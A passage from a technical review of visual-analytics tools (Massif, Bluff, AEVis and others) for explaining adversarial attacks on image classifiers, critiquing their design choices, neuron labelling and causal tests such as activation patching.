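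A separate threshold for each neuron is often better than either rule. The researcher can record the neuron's activation on benign images from many classes and count it as highly active when it exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of those values. A neuron that is always strongly active would then no longer appear on every list.

### Grouping neurons by image region

Li and colleagues instead group neurons by where each one responds in one selected image. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, their system keeps the pixels in the region that excites the neuron and blacks out the rest. It compares two neurons by subtracting one masked image from the other and taking the square root of the summed squared differences. Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar neurons first, then merges the resulting clusters until all 512 neurons form a single tree.

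The user can select any branch of the tree and see the intersection or the union of its neurons' regions. Neuron 403, whose response moved from the cat's face to its feet, belongs to a cluster of three neurons that all shift this way. Two levels up, the 36 neurons in a larger cluster share no region on the benign image. On the adversarial image, all 36 respond to the feet and none responds to the face. A ranking would scatter these neurons and make their common shift hard to notice.

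For a picture of a plane, the largest cluster contains 95 neurons that respond to nothing in the image. Li and colleagues call these neurons "dead" and suggest leaving them out of further analysis. Another 28 neurons respond to the plane's body and wheels, and 17 respond to the sky above it.

That could remove an important part of the attack, because neurons that are inactive on one image of a plane may respond to other images or to the attacked version of this one. Neuron 214, for example, is inactive on the benign plane but responds to the wheels in the adversarial image, where it is among the neurons that most raise the probability of "car". If the clusters come from the benign image alone, as the description of the plane example suggests, neuron 214 is probably one of the 95. Clustering the neurons by their regions on both images would put it in a different cluster.

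Comparing masked pixels also makes the result depend on brightness. Suppose black is 0 and white is 1, and two neurons each respond to a region of 100 pixels. One region is a black tyre with brightness 0.05, and the other is a white fuselage with brightness 0.9. In one colour channel, the tyre neuron's distance from an inactive neuron is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, while the fuselage neuron's is √(100 × 0.9²) = 9. The tyre neuron could therefore easily be placed in the inactive cluster. Li and colleagues tried other distances, including one based on the overlap between regions, and found no obvious advantage in any of them, but comparing the regions as plain black-and-white masks would remove the dependence on brightness with almost no extra effort.

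### How the systems draw neurons and groups

Two other systems show how an attacked image compares with whole classes. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) draws the distribution of each neuron's activation. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) draws each image as a line through the layers. The table compares their choices with those of the four main systems.

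| System | Position | Hue | Line width | Order | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massif | Suppressed neurons on the left, shared in the middle, emphasised on the right | Blue, purple and orange, with blends for easily changed neurons | Not stated | Easily changed neurons nearest the shared group | A synthetic image of what the neuron responds to |
| Bluff | One row for each layer, one region for each group | Green for source, blue for target, orange for both, red for attack-only | Influence of the connection | Last layer at the top | Inner rectangle for the weaker attack, outer for the stronger |
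| AEVis, 2020 | Distance between curves shows the difference between datapaths | Blue for source, orange for adversarial, purple for target | Constant | Adversarial curve in the middle | Height shows activation difference or contribution |
| Li and colleagues | Height shows activation times weight | Class label | Constant for curves | Chosen vulnerability score | Band shows the confidence interval for a class |
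| Activation profiles | Height shows which images a layer treats as similar | Class label | Constant | Layers from left to right | Brightness shows how many images lie at one height |
| NeuralDivergence | Horizontal position shows activation | One hue for each class and selected image | Not used | Chosen activation or difference | Opacity shows how many images have that activation |

Massif's horizontal layout makes the three groups easy to find, but the order within them can be misread. Das and colleagues put the most easily changed neurons next to the shared ones and blend their colours with purple, because they see these neurons as lying on the border between the two classes. But the shared neurons stay active under attack, so a reader could reasonably assume that a purple-blue neuron next to them is only slightly suppressed, when it is one of the first to stop activating. A separate scale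 showing the lowest attack strength that changes each neuron would be clearer.

Bluff uses its nested rectangles to compare two attack strengths without changing the hues. The inner rectangle has colour if the neuron is on the weaker attack's pathway, and the outer one if it is on the stronger attack's. With a cut-off of 5, the six-channel example contains all four combinations:

- A and E have only the inner rectangle coloured.
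- D and F have only the outer rectangle coloured.
- C has both coloured.
- B has neither coloured, because both attacks push it below the cut-off.

The design shows membership in a pathway well, but the rectangles do not show how much a neuron's activation changed. D's rectangle would look the same whether the weak attack raised D's activation to 4.9 or left it at 1.

### Curves and treemaps in AEVis

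The 2018 version of AEVis showed how similar two datapaths were with one dot for each layer. Experts told Cao and colleagues that the dots did not show clearly how the datapaths separate and merge, and that they wanted to compare three datapaths at once. The 2020 version draws the source, target and adversarial datapaths as three curves of equal width, which run through a diagram of the network like branches of a river. The distance between the two outer curves shows how much the source and target datapaths differ. The adversarial curve lies between them, closer to the datapath it resembles more.

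This makes a change from one class towards the other easy to see, but it has no place for an adversarial datapath that differs greatly from both. In the six-channel example, if the datapaths consist of the channels with an activation of at least 5, the source datapath is A, B and C, the target datapath is C and D, and the datapath under the weak attack is A, C and E. With the distance measure from the previous section, the source and target are √3, or 1.73, apart. The adversarial datapath is 1.41 from the source and 1.73 from the target.

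AEVis preserves the ratio between the last two distances but fits them into the gap of 1.73 between the source and target curves. It would draw the adversarial curve about 0.78 from the source and 0.95 from the target, just over half the real distances. The adversarial datapath is so far from both partly because of E, the attack-only channel, but the curves don't show this. Printing the three distances beside each layer would fix this.

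Once the expert selects a layer, AEVis shows its neurons in a treemap, a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles for the different sets. With the strong attack in the same example, separate parts would hold the neurons only in the source datapath (A and B), those in all three datapaths (C), those in both the adversarial and target datapaths (D), and those only in the adversarial datapath (F). The treemap shows this last group, which the curves don't show. Three datapaths can have up to seven parts, four can have 15 and five can have 31, so the design suits only a few images at a time.

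In the treemap, the height of a solid fill shows the difference in activation between two images, and the height of a dotted fill shows a neuron's contribution to a selected activation or to the prediction. Height is a good choice because people usually compare lengths more accurately than shades of colour. But a change in activation can be negative, and Cao and colleagues do not explain how the fill shows a decrease. A bar that extends up or down from a central line would show both increases and decreases.

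Before adopting this design, Liu and colleagues clustered similar neurons and drew each cluster as a stack of rectangles. The number of rectangles grew with the logarithm of the cluster's size, so a cluster of ten neurons had two rectangles and a cluster of a hundred had three. This saved space but made large and small clusters look almost alike.

### Curves, profiles and distributions

Li and colleagues draw two curves over the two bands that define the band gaps. The curves show activation multiplied by weight, one for the selected benign image and one for its adversarial version. Sorting the neurons by band gap puts the largest gaps at the two ends of the horizontal axis, and the user can zoom in on, for example, the 25 neurons at one end.

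The bands help the reader judge whether a change is unusual for the class. The curves are less suitable, because a line between two points normally suggests that the values in between mean something. Here each point is a separate neuron, and neighbours on the axis may have nothing in common except similar scores. Re-sorting the neurons also changes the shape of the curve. A dot for each neuron would show the same information without suggesting a trend.

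An activation profile summarises each layer's response to an image as one number. The projection method UMAP assigns these numbers so that images with similar activity usually receive similar values. Cantareira and colleagues add a constraint that keeps each class at roughly the same height from one layer to the next. They then draw the benign and adversarial images as lines over a background of other images.

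They first tried this on a network with four convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits. A "0" and its attacked version followed similar lines through the first two layers, then separated at the third, and by the fourth the attacked image was among the images of "9". Among the third layer's 16 neurons, they identified four whose activation changed in the same direction as the difference between an ordinary "0" and an ordinary "9". Several other neurons also changed greatly, but their changes did not match any difference between the classes, so these neurons resemble Bluff's attack-only neurons.

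The attack made a deeper network, MobileNet V2, classify a panda as a kelpie, a breed of dog. Cantareira and colleagues first displayed 11 of the network's 157 layers and saw the lines separate between two blocks. They then displayed every layer in the second of those blocks to locate the separation more precisely. This is an efficient way to search a deep network before looking at individual neurons.

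Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot preserve all the differences between images. The attacked "0" may lie near the nines because its activity resembles theirs, or because a single vertical axis has no better place for activity that resembles neither class. The choice of background images also matters. For the panda, they used five animal classes so that unrelated classes would not take up most of the axis. Before treating a sudden separation as the start of the error, a researcher should check that the distance between the full lists of activations grows at the same layer.

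NeuralDivergence shows each neuron separately and needs no cut-off for "highly active". Each neuron has a horizontal bar for each class, and a section of the bar is more opaque if more images produce that activation. Dots mark the activations of the selected benign and attacked images. Under the weak attack, the attacked image's dot for channel E would be at 5, while both bars would be darkest near 1, so the reader could see that E behaves unlike either class. The dot for D would be at 4, and the source bar would be darkest near 1 and the target bar near 6, so the reader could see that D has moved towards the target.

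Park and colleagues illustrate the design with an attack that changes a single pixel of a cat picture, which the network then classifies as a dog. In the last two layers, the attacked cat activates the neurons quite differently from most dogs. Their imagined user wonders whether such differences could reveal attacks, but the example contains only one attacked image and the paper does not test the idea. The design's main drawback is its height. At five screen pixels per bar, a chart of 512 neurons would be 2,560 pixels tall, more than twice the height of an ordinary monitor. The design is therefore best for neurons the researcher has already selected.

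### Colour

Bluff's green, orange and red may look similar to readers with red-green colour blindness, which affects about one man in 12 and one woman in 200 among people of northern European descent. But Das and colleagues made position the main cue and colour the secondary one. Each group has its own region, so these readers can still identify the groups as long as the regions have labels.

The heat maps in the 2018 version of AEVis use only colour to show the sign of an activation, with red for negative and green for positive. Position shows only where in the image the neuron responds. The 2020 version avoids the red-green pair by using shades of green, with darker shades for higher activations. When the sign of a change matters, blue and red are safer for colour-blind readers, and Cantareira and colleagues use them to show which image activates a neuron more.

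NeuralDivergence uses red dots for the attacked image and black dots for the benign one. People who lack the receptors for red light see red as much darker than others do, so they may confuse the two colours. Using circles for one image and triangles for the other would solve this. Massif's blend of blue and purple is also difficult for many readers, because purple differs from blue mainly in the amount of red it contains.

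The same colour often has different meanings in different systems. Orange marks emphasised neurons in Massif, neurons important for both classes in Bluff, and the adversarial image in AEVis. Massif also shows the attacked group in red in its introductory diagram but in orange in its interface. A researcher comparing two systems on the same attack should therefore redraw the results with one set of colours.

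The number of colours is also limited, which is one reason Li and colleagues show only a few of the Places365 classes. Direct labels and different shapes are usually enough to make a picture of four groups readable without colour. Printing it in black and white is a quick way to check.

### Clutter and the comparison of graphs

Under Bluff's cut-offs, a layer has at most 25 highlighted neurons for a single attack strength. Nine layers can therefore have up to 225 highlighted neurons and 8 × 25 × 25 = 5,000 connections between neighbouring layers. With all ten strengths, the limits are 630 neurons and 39,200 connections. Even with the strongest connections drawn thickest, thousands of thin lines can cover one another.

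The other systems reduce clutter differently. Massif highlights a neuron's most influential incoming connections when the user hovers over it. Li and colleagues draw no connections between neurons because they study a single layer. AEVis first shows around 50 selected layers or groups of layers, arranged in rows like lines of text, and avoids splitting any of the network's building blocks across rows.

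*Weighted Graph Comparison Techniques for Brain Connectivity Analysis* (Alper, Bach and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled experiment in which people compared the connection strengths of two networks. They did better with adjacency matrices than with node-link diagrams. A node-link diagram draws connections as lines, while an adjacency matrix is a grid with one row and one column for each node and a cell for each possible connection.

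The result is directly relevant to Bluff because Das and colleagues took the idea for their inner and outer rectangles from this paper. They applied it to the neurons, though, and kept the connections as lines. A matrix would probably work better for a user who wants to know which connections an attack strengthens. Its rows could be the 25 neurons of one layer and its columns the 25 neurons of the next. Each of the 625 cells could show the change in influence, with blue for a fall and red for a rise.

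Lines are still better for following a signal through several layers. Experiments have generally found node-link diagrams better for following paths and for small, sparse networks, and matrices better for large or dense ones. Alper and colleagues' experiment also used brain connectivity, so the result may not carry over exactly to neurons under attack. A sensible compromise is to use matrices to find the connections that changed most, then draw only those as lines.

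### Printed figures and interactive tools

A printed figure has to fix the classes, the attack strength and the cut-off, and it usually has room for only a few examples of what each neuron responds to. In Bluff, hovering over a neuron shows these examples and the neuron's activation at every attack strength. For channel E, this would show the rise and fall in activation that a picture of the strong attack leaves out.

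Users can filter a crowded graph to show, for instance, only the neurons that the attack excites most. Linked views connect different kinds of information. In Li and colleagues' system, selecting the cell for cats misclassified as dogs shows those image pairs. Selecting one pair updates the neuron curves, and selecting a neuron shows its image region and its place in the cluster tree. With separate printed figures, the reader would have to look up the same image and neuron number several times.

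In an interactive view, a pointer can rest on only one neuron at a time, so the user has to compare its details with others from memory. A series of small printed panels, one for each attack strength and with every neuron in the same place, makes that comparison easier. Most of these designs work in print. Activation profiles, for example, come from an interactive tool, but their lines and histograms are readable on paper.

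An interactive tool also makes it easy to keep changing the settings until an interesting pattern appears. Ten attack strengths give 45 pairs to compare, and ten filter settings for each would make 450 views for every pair of classes. Some of these views may show a striking contrast by chance. Saving the settings lets another person recreate the view, and reporting how many settings the user tried helps readers judge how surprising the pattern is.

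### More attack-only neurons under weak attacks

Bluff's most striking finding is that a weaker attack can have more attack-only neurons than a stronger one. For the diamondback snakes mentioned earlier, the attack at a strength of 0.1 had about three times as many as the one at 0.5. Two other pairs of classes gave similar results.

| Source class | Target class | Attack-only neurons, weaker attack | Attack-only neurons, stronger attack |
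|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake | Vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance | Street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda | Armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, the attack-only neurons responded to things such as spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that a weak attack causes the error by combining many unrelated features, which they call "death by a thousand cuts". On this reading, a stronger attack can activate the target class's features more directly.

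The idea is plausible, and all three pairs fit it, but the rule for choosing neurons could produce the same pattern. Bluff keeps five neurons per layer for each attack strength, so attack-only neurons can drop off the list under a stronger attack even if their activity doesn't fall.

| Neurons | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two source neurons | 9 each | 7 each |
| Three attack-only neurons | 5 each | 6 each |
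| Three target neurons | 3 each | 10 each |

Under the weaker attack, the five most active neurons are the two source neurons and the three attack-only neurons. Under the stronger attack, the top five are the three target neurons and the two source neurons. The three attack-only neurons are no longer in the top five, although each has become more active.

The counts are also puzzlingly high. Five neurons in each of nine layers gives at most 45 for one attack strength, so the 42 in the ambulance example would fill 93% of the places. That would leave only three places for other neurons, so every layer would have at least two attack-only neurons among its five, including the first of the nine, where the attack should have had little effect. If Bluff's pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack at a strength of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about a fifteenth of a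 brightness level. It is hard to see how so small a change could bring neurons from outside the ten most active into the top five so early in the network.

A difference between the sets of images is a more likely explanation for the early layers, since Bluff includes only the images on which each attack succeeded. Das and colleagues counted the neurons with a filter set to the 30% most activated in each layer, but they do not explain how the filter works with the limits of five and ten. If the filter loosened those limits, the maximum of 45 would not apply.

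The counts are also a poor guide to how much the neurons contribute to the error. In the six-channel example with a cut-off of 5, each attack has one attack-only channel, but E supplies 1.6 points of the 4.3-point rise in the margin under the weak attack, while F supplies none of the 6.8-point rise under the strong one. Bluff counts a neuron only if it is among the five most active in its layer. If an attack slightly raised the activation of hundreds of neurons, as the phrase "a thousand cuts" suggests, the count might miss all of them.

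Das and colleagues have published Bluff's code and data, so other researchers can test the result. Four checks would be particularly useful.

1. Count the attack-only neurons separately for each layer, using only images on which both attacks succeed. If most of the excess in the early layers disappears, it came from comparing different images.
2. Repeat the count with lists of different lengths and with a separate activation level for each neuron. If the weaker attack has more attack-only neurons under every rule, the limit of five is not the cause.
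3. Draw random sets of benign source images, each as large as the set of successfully attacked images, and process them as if they were adversarial. Any "attack-only" neurons in these sets come from the sampling and the cut-offs, so their number is the baseline for the real counts.
4. Add up the attack-only neurons' effects on the margin at each strength. The "thousand cuts" reading predicts that they account for a larger share of the error under the weaker attack, with the effect spread over many neurons.

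## Working out what a highlighted neuron responds to

A highlighted neuron is identified only by a number, such as 214 or 403. To interpret it, a researcher works out which patterns activate it and gives it a label such as "wheel" or "cat's face". The researcher can use a synthetic image, patches from real photographs, and a mask over the image under study. The published explanations of particular attacks all depend on such labels, so a wrong label can make an explanation wrong even if the activations behind it are correct.

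### Synthetic images, real patches and masks

Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image that strongly activates one neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. PGD uses a similar procedure but limits how much the pixels can change.

Simply optimising an image to activate a neuron tends to produce adversarial patterns if the network has not had adversarial training, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel explain in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly during optimisation, which favours patterns that survive such movements. This makes the final image easier to interpret but may remove the patterns that an attack uses. A neuron's synthetic image can look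 like a bird even if an attacker can activate the neuron without adding anything birdlike to the picture.

Dataset examples are patches of the photographs that activate the neuron most. They show how it responds to real images, but they make it hard to tell which of several features that occur together it responds to. If every patch shows a dog's face, the neuron may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. A synthetic image is sometimes better because it can contain an eye without a face.

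Both aids show only what activates the neuron most. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 for wheels and 8 for dark round windows. The nine image patches that activate it most may all show wheels, so the researcher labels it "wheel". If an attack raises its activation to 7, the researcher may conclude that the network has detected a wheel, although a window could have produced the same value.

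The mask shows where the neuron responds in one image. Li and colleagues resize the image, for example from 224 by 224 pixels to 120 by 120, and enlarge the neuron's grid to the same size. They then black out every part of the image where the grid's value is below a chosen threshold.

The mask shows where a neuron responds, but not what it responds to. A mask over a wheel could mean that the neuron responds to wheels, dark round shapes or objects touching the ground. The mask's edges are also less exact than they look. Each position in a 14 by 14 grid becomes a square of about 9 by 9 pixels when the mask is enlarged, but receives signals from a much larger part of the image. The problem is worse for CIFAR-10, because the usual version of ResNet18 for these small images ends in a 4 by 4 grid, where each position corresponds to a sixteenth of the image.

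A more accurate method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the neuron's activation changes. Li and colleagues chose the enlarged grid because it needs only one run of the network, while covering patches needs a run for each patch position. The extra runs are worth the time for the few neurons that an explanation depends on.

### The panda and the cannon

In the earlier panda example, the AEVis expert attributed the error to a missed ear and a falsely detected eye. He began in a layer where the benign and adversarial datapaths had clearly separated, and chose the channel with the largest difference in activation. He concluded from the channel's example images that it detects round black shapes such as a panda's ears.

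The expert marked the ear and looked for the earlier channel that contributed most to the difference. This was the channel for boundaries between black and white. He repeated the search from two deeper layers and found the same channel both times, which convinced him that it was the root cause. But he marked the same part of the image in each search, so the three results are not independent.

To explain why the network chose "monkey", he kept that region and looked for the channel that contributed most to the prediction. That channel responds to monkeys in general, and in the adversarial panda image it was active in the top right corner, where there was no monkey. He traced this response back to a channel for monkey faces and then to one for animal eyes.

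The evidence for the eye is stronger, because the spot that resembles one seems to come from the attack. The dark strip and lighter patches that he took for a nose and cheeks are also in the original photograph, and he noticed them only after asking himself whether the corner contained a monkey's face. Someone who knows that the target class is "monkey" will probably find something monkey-like in many patches of black and white fur. A simple test would be to show the corner, along with corners of other panda photographs, to people who do not know the target class, and ask which looks most like an animal's face.

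The same expert examined a cannon that the network classified as a racket. A channel for cannon wheels responded less to the adversarial image, and he traced this to an earlier channel that no longer detected the wheel shafts. He suggested that the attack had blurred the edges of the shafts. This would be easy to check by measuring the contrast along those edges in the two images, but the paper gives no such measurement. Two other channels, which he labelled "net" and "racket throat", responded to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount, and Cao and colleagues report that the attack strengthened both responses.

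### Blue birds in a picture of a snake

In Bluff's best-known example, an attack makes the network classify a diamondback snake as a vine snake. Vine snakes are green, and the pathway to this class includes neurons for "green leaves" and "green bumps". But the attack also strongly activates several neurons whose patches show blue things, including blue birds. Das and colleagues conclude that the attack uses a pathway for blue as an alternative route to the vine snake neurons.

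The activations show that these neurons respond more strongly to the adversarial snakes, but the part of the conclusion about blue depends entirely on the labels. The attack changes the image too little to add a blue bird, and probably too little to add any visible blue. "Blue bird" describes the photographs that activate the neuron most, while the adversarial snake may activate it through a faint pattern that has no name. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which superposition could explain, and blue birds may just be the one that activates it most.

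Even on ordinary photographs, it is unclear from the label whether the neuron responds to the colour or to the bird. A researcher can run grey versions of the patches through the network, then other pictures with their colours shifted towards blue. If the grey birds still activate the neuron and the blue pictures do not, the idea of a "blue" pathway is wrong. A researcher could also quickly check how much blue the attack adds to the snake photographs.

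### Wheels, faces and feet

Li and colleagues tell five stories based on masks, two about CIFAR-10 images and three about scenes from Places365.

| Original class | Wrong class | Neuron | Benign image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Car | 476 | Wheels and tail | No region |
| Plane | Car | 214 | No region | Wheels |
| Cat | Dog | 403 | Face | Feet |
| Operating room | Clean room | 169 | Hands and operating table | Surgical gowns |
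| Boxing ring | Martial arts gym | 470 | Ropes | Strongly suppressed |
| Boxing ring | Martial arts gym | 29 | Little activation | People in the ring |
| Cockpit | Airplane cabin | 154 | Instrument panel | Window |

The strongest evidence comes from images of planes and cars. Neuron 476 responds to the wheels in benign images of planes but stops under attack, while neuron 214 starts responding to them. Li and colleagues found the reverse in cars misclassified as planes, where neuron 214 stopped responding to the wheels and neuron 476 started. They interpret this to mean that the network still detects wheels after the attack, but through the neuron that normally detects them on the other kind of vehicle.

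Some of this pattern would appear regardless of what the two neurons detect. Li and colleagues chose them because they had the largest band gaps, so one is active mainly for planes and the other mainly for cars. An attack that makes the network classify planes as cars should lower the first neuron's activation and raise the second's. The evidence from the masks that the neurons detect wheels is weaker, because the published figure shows only six images for each neuron and condition. Neuron 476 also responds to the tail, so it may detect the outline of an aircraft rather than its wheels. Photographs of planes in flight with their wheels retracted would help to distinguish these possibilities. One of the experts who tried the system suggested pasting a car's wheels onto a plane, which would directly test the label for neuron 214.

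Neuron 403 is harder to interpret, because its response moves from the cat's face to its feet while the product of its activation and weight barely changes. In dogs misclassified as cats, the response moves from the feet to the face. Li and colleagues infer that the neuron detects faces in cats and feet in dogs, and that the attack makes it detect the feature of the wrong class.

The attack changes only the input, not the network, so neuron 403 applies the same filter to both images. Even on benign images, the neuron responds to both cats' faces and dogs' feet, so "cat's face" is an incomplete label. It may respond to a single pattern that occurs in both, or to two unrelated patterns.

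The threshold can also exaggerate the move. Suppose the grid has a value of 8 over the face and 6 over the feet in the benign image, and the attack swaps the two values. With a threshold of 7, the mask jumps from the face to the feet, but with a threshold of 5, both masks show the face and the feet, and the neuron hardly seems to have changed. Drawing the grid itself in shades of one colour, with the same scale for both images, avoids the problem.

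This neuron's shift is also unlikely to have contributed much to the error. Pooling makes the class scores independent of where in the image the neuron responds. If its pooled activation is the same before and after the attack, neuron 403 adds the same amount to every class score. Its move to the feet may still be a useful sign that the attack has changed the signals from earlier layers, which other neurons also receive. The same reasoning applies to neurons 169 and 154, so their pooled activations should appear beside their masks.

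### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

If a set of reference images explains a neuron, a person who has seen them should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using InceptionV1, the network used in Massif and Bluff. Participants saw some images that activate a channel very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

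In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% of trials with real photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who knew these networks and people who did not.

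Participants were also more accurate when they saw more reference images. With a single strongly activating image, they were correct in 73% of trials if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the figures were 91% and 72%. Massif draws one synthetic image for each neuron, which is the least informative of these arrangements. Bluff adds photographs but no weakly activating examples, which three participants said had been important to their decisions.

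These figures are close to the best that people can do, because Borowski and colleagues took the new photographs from the two extremes of each channel's range. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to the study of attacks, in which people had to predict the effect of a change to an image. The task used two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more.

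Participants who saw no reference images were correct in 60% of trials, and those who saw synthetic images in 67%. Photographs and the other kinds of reference image gave 66% to 67%, with no significant difference between them. The study recruited 323 people online and also tested two of its own authors, who performed at a similar level. Reference images improved the predictions by only about seven percentage points. Even without knowing anything about the neuron, people did better than chance, perhaps by assuming that the main object matters most. An expert who guesses correctly about a panda's ear may therefore be relying as much on knowledge of pandas as on the neuron's label.

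In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were correct about 80% of the time for every network, but their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photographs. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network for which both were available. Synthetic images helped more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, so neuron labels may not be equally reliable when a normal network is compared with a robust one.

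All three experiments used real photographs, some with a covered square, and people never had to predict how a neuron would respond to an adversarial image. That is harder because the visible content stays the same while the neuron's response changes. The 80% to 92% in the easier tasks is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how far to trust a label under attack.

### When a synthetic image misleads

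Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to a neuron's behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images generated during feature visualisation, which is easy because those images start as noise. The circuit passes on the signal of a feather neuron if the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut neuron if it is synthetic. The resulting neuron responds only to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

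Applying this trick to every neuron in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method made all 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same synthetic image, with no change in accuracy. This matters in practice mainly when a network's supplier might want to mislead the person examining it.

Their test of an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant to most users. They made synthetic images for the neurons that represent classes, then compared the activity these images produce in each earlier layer with the activity photographs produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the activity from a synthetic cat image resembled the activity from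 a cat photograph no more than the activity from a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

So the synthetic image and the photographs activate the same final neuron largely through different earlier neurons. The test covers class neurons, not the hidden channels that Bluff and Massif highlight. Some difference in the earliest layers is also harmless, since a drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in colour and texture too. But Geirhos and colleagues also found the mismatch in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects.

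They also proved, more generally, that someone who knows only which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, cannot reliably predict whether its response to a third image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because neurons with the same two extremes can behave in opposite ways in between. The proof rules out a guarantee, so feature visualisation may still work well for many real neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore a network and form ideas, but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

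### How to give a neuron a label that can fail

In the published cases, the researchers mostly wrote the labels after seeing the images they wanted to explain. It is better to settle on a label first and then look for images that could contradict it.

1. Before looking at any adversarial image, collect benign photographs that activate the neuron strongly, moderately and hardly at all. Use half of them to find a label and set the other half aside.
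2. Write the label as a rule that another person can apply, together with at least one rival. For neuron 214, the candidates could be "a car's wheel", "any wheel" and "a dark round shape near the ground".
3. Add test images that separate the candidates, such as aircraft wheels, cars with hidden wheels, and a black ball on grass.
4. Ask a second person, who sees the label but not the activations, to sort the test images into those that fit it and those that do not. Repeat this with a label borrowed from another neuron as a control.
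5. In the images that fit, cover the labelled feature, and in separate copies cover an area of the same size elsewhere. The activation should fall more when the feature is covered.
6. Only then apply the label to adversarial images. Whoever interprets the mask should not know the target class.

Two numbers summarise the sorting. The first is the share of pairs in which the fitting image activates the neuron more, when every fitting image is paired with every non-fitting one. With 20 images of each kind there are 400 pairs, so 340 correct pairs give a score of 0.85. A useless label would score about 0.5 if the two groups differed only in whether they fit the label, but fitting images often differ in other ways, so the borrowed label gives a fairer baseline.

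A label can score highly on the pairs even if the neuron also responds to something else, so the researcher also measures the label's coverage at the activation level that the attack produces. If the attack raises the neuron's activation to 7, the researcher collects benign photographs with activations near 7 and counts how many fit the label. For the neuron that responds to both wheels and round windows, perhaps 12 of 20 would show wheels. The label "wheel" would then have a coverage of 60%, and it would be misleading to report that the attack made the network detect a wheel.

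Even a label with high coverage may not apply to the adversarial image, because the attack can activate the neuron by another route. The comparison that Geirhos and colleagues made for synthetic images can be adapted to test this. The researcher lists the signed contributions of all the earlier neurons to the highlighted one, as described in the section on tracing connections, and correlates the lists from different images:

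route score = (r_attack − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

Here r_attack is the average correlation between the adversarial image and photographs that fit the label, r_same is the average among those photographs, and r_other is the average between them and photographs that do not fit. If these values are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. This would mean that the adversarial image activates the "wheel" neuron mostly through signals that real wheels do not produce. A score near 1 would support the label, but researchers would still need to change the neuron's activation and run the network again to confirm that it contributes to the error.

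It helps to choose the pass marks before the test, for example 0.8 for both the pairs and the coverage. If a neuron fails, the researcher can try a broader label, give it two labels, or leave it unlabelled. Bluff and Massif place example images beside every neuron they show, which encourages the reader to find a name for each. Marking unlabelled neurons with a grey question mark would show how much of a pathway nobody can yet interpret.

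## Testing whether the highlighted neurons cause the error

A neuron can change a lot under attack, have a reliable label and still play no part in the error. To test whether it contributes, a researcher changes the neuron's activation, reruns the later layers and measures how the margin changes. When the new value comes from another run of the network, researchers call this activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the usual criterion, that an activation is causally responsible for a behaviour if patching it changes the prediction. This criterion can miss important neurons, because an attack may spread the error over several of them.

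### Deleting, restoring and inserting a neuron

Researchers use three basic tests.

- Deletion sets the neuron to zero while the network processes the adversarial image. If the margin falls below zero, the error depended on the neuron's signal.
- Restoration gives the neuron its benign value while the network processes the adversarial image. The fall in the margin measures how much the attack's change to this neuron contributes to the error.
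- Insertion gives the neuron its adversarial value while the network processes the benign image. If the margin rises above zero, the change in this neuron is enough to cause the error without any other.

In the six-channel example, the margin is +3.3 under the strong attack and −3.5 on the benign source images. The table gives the margin after each test.

| Channel | Deleted from the adversarial run | Restored in the adversarial run | Inserted into the benign run |
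|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| B | +3.5 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| C | +3.3 | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| D | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| E | +2.5 | +2.9 | −3.1 |
| F | +3.3 | +3.3 | −3.5 |

Deleting D undoes the attack, but restoring D to its benign activation does not. Deletion removes all of the 3.5 that D's activation of 7 adds to the margin, including the 0.5 that D already contributes on the benign image. Restoration removes only the 3.0 that the attack added.

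Deletion is misleading for A as well. The attack does much of its damage by lowering A from 8 to 2, and deleting A lowers it further, so the margin rises to +4.1. A researcher who relied on deletion would conclude that A was still protecting the network and miss that it is the second-largest cause of the error. F has no effect in any of the tests, although Bluff's rule would draw it in red as an attack-only neuron.

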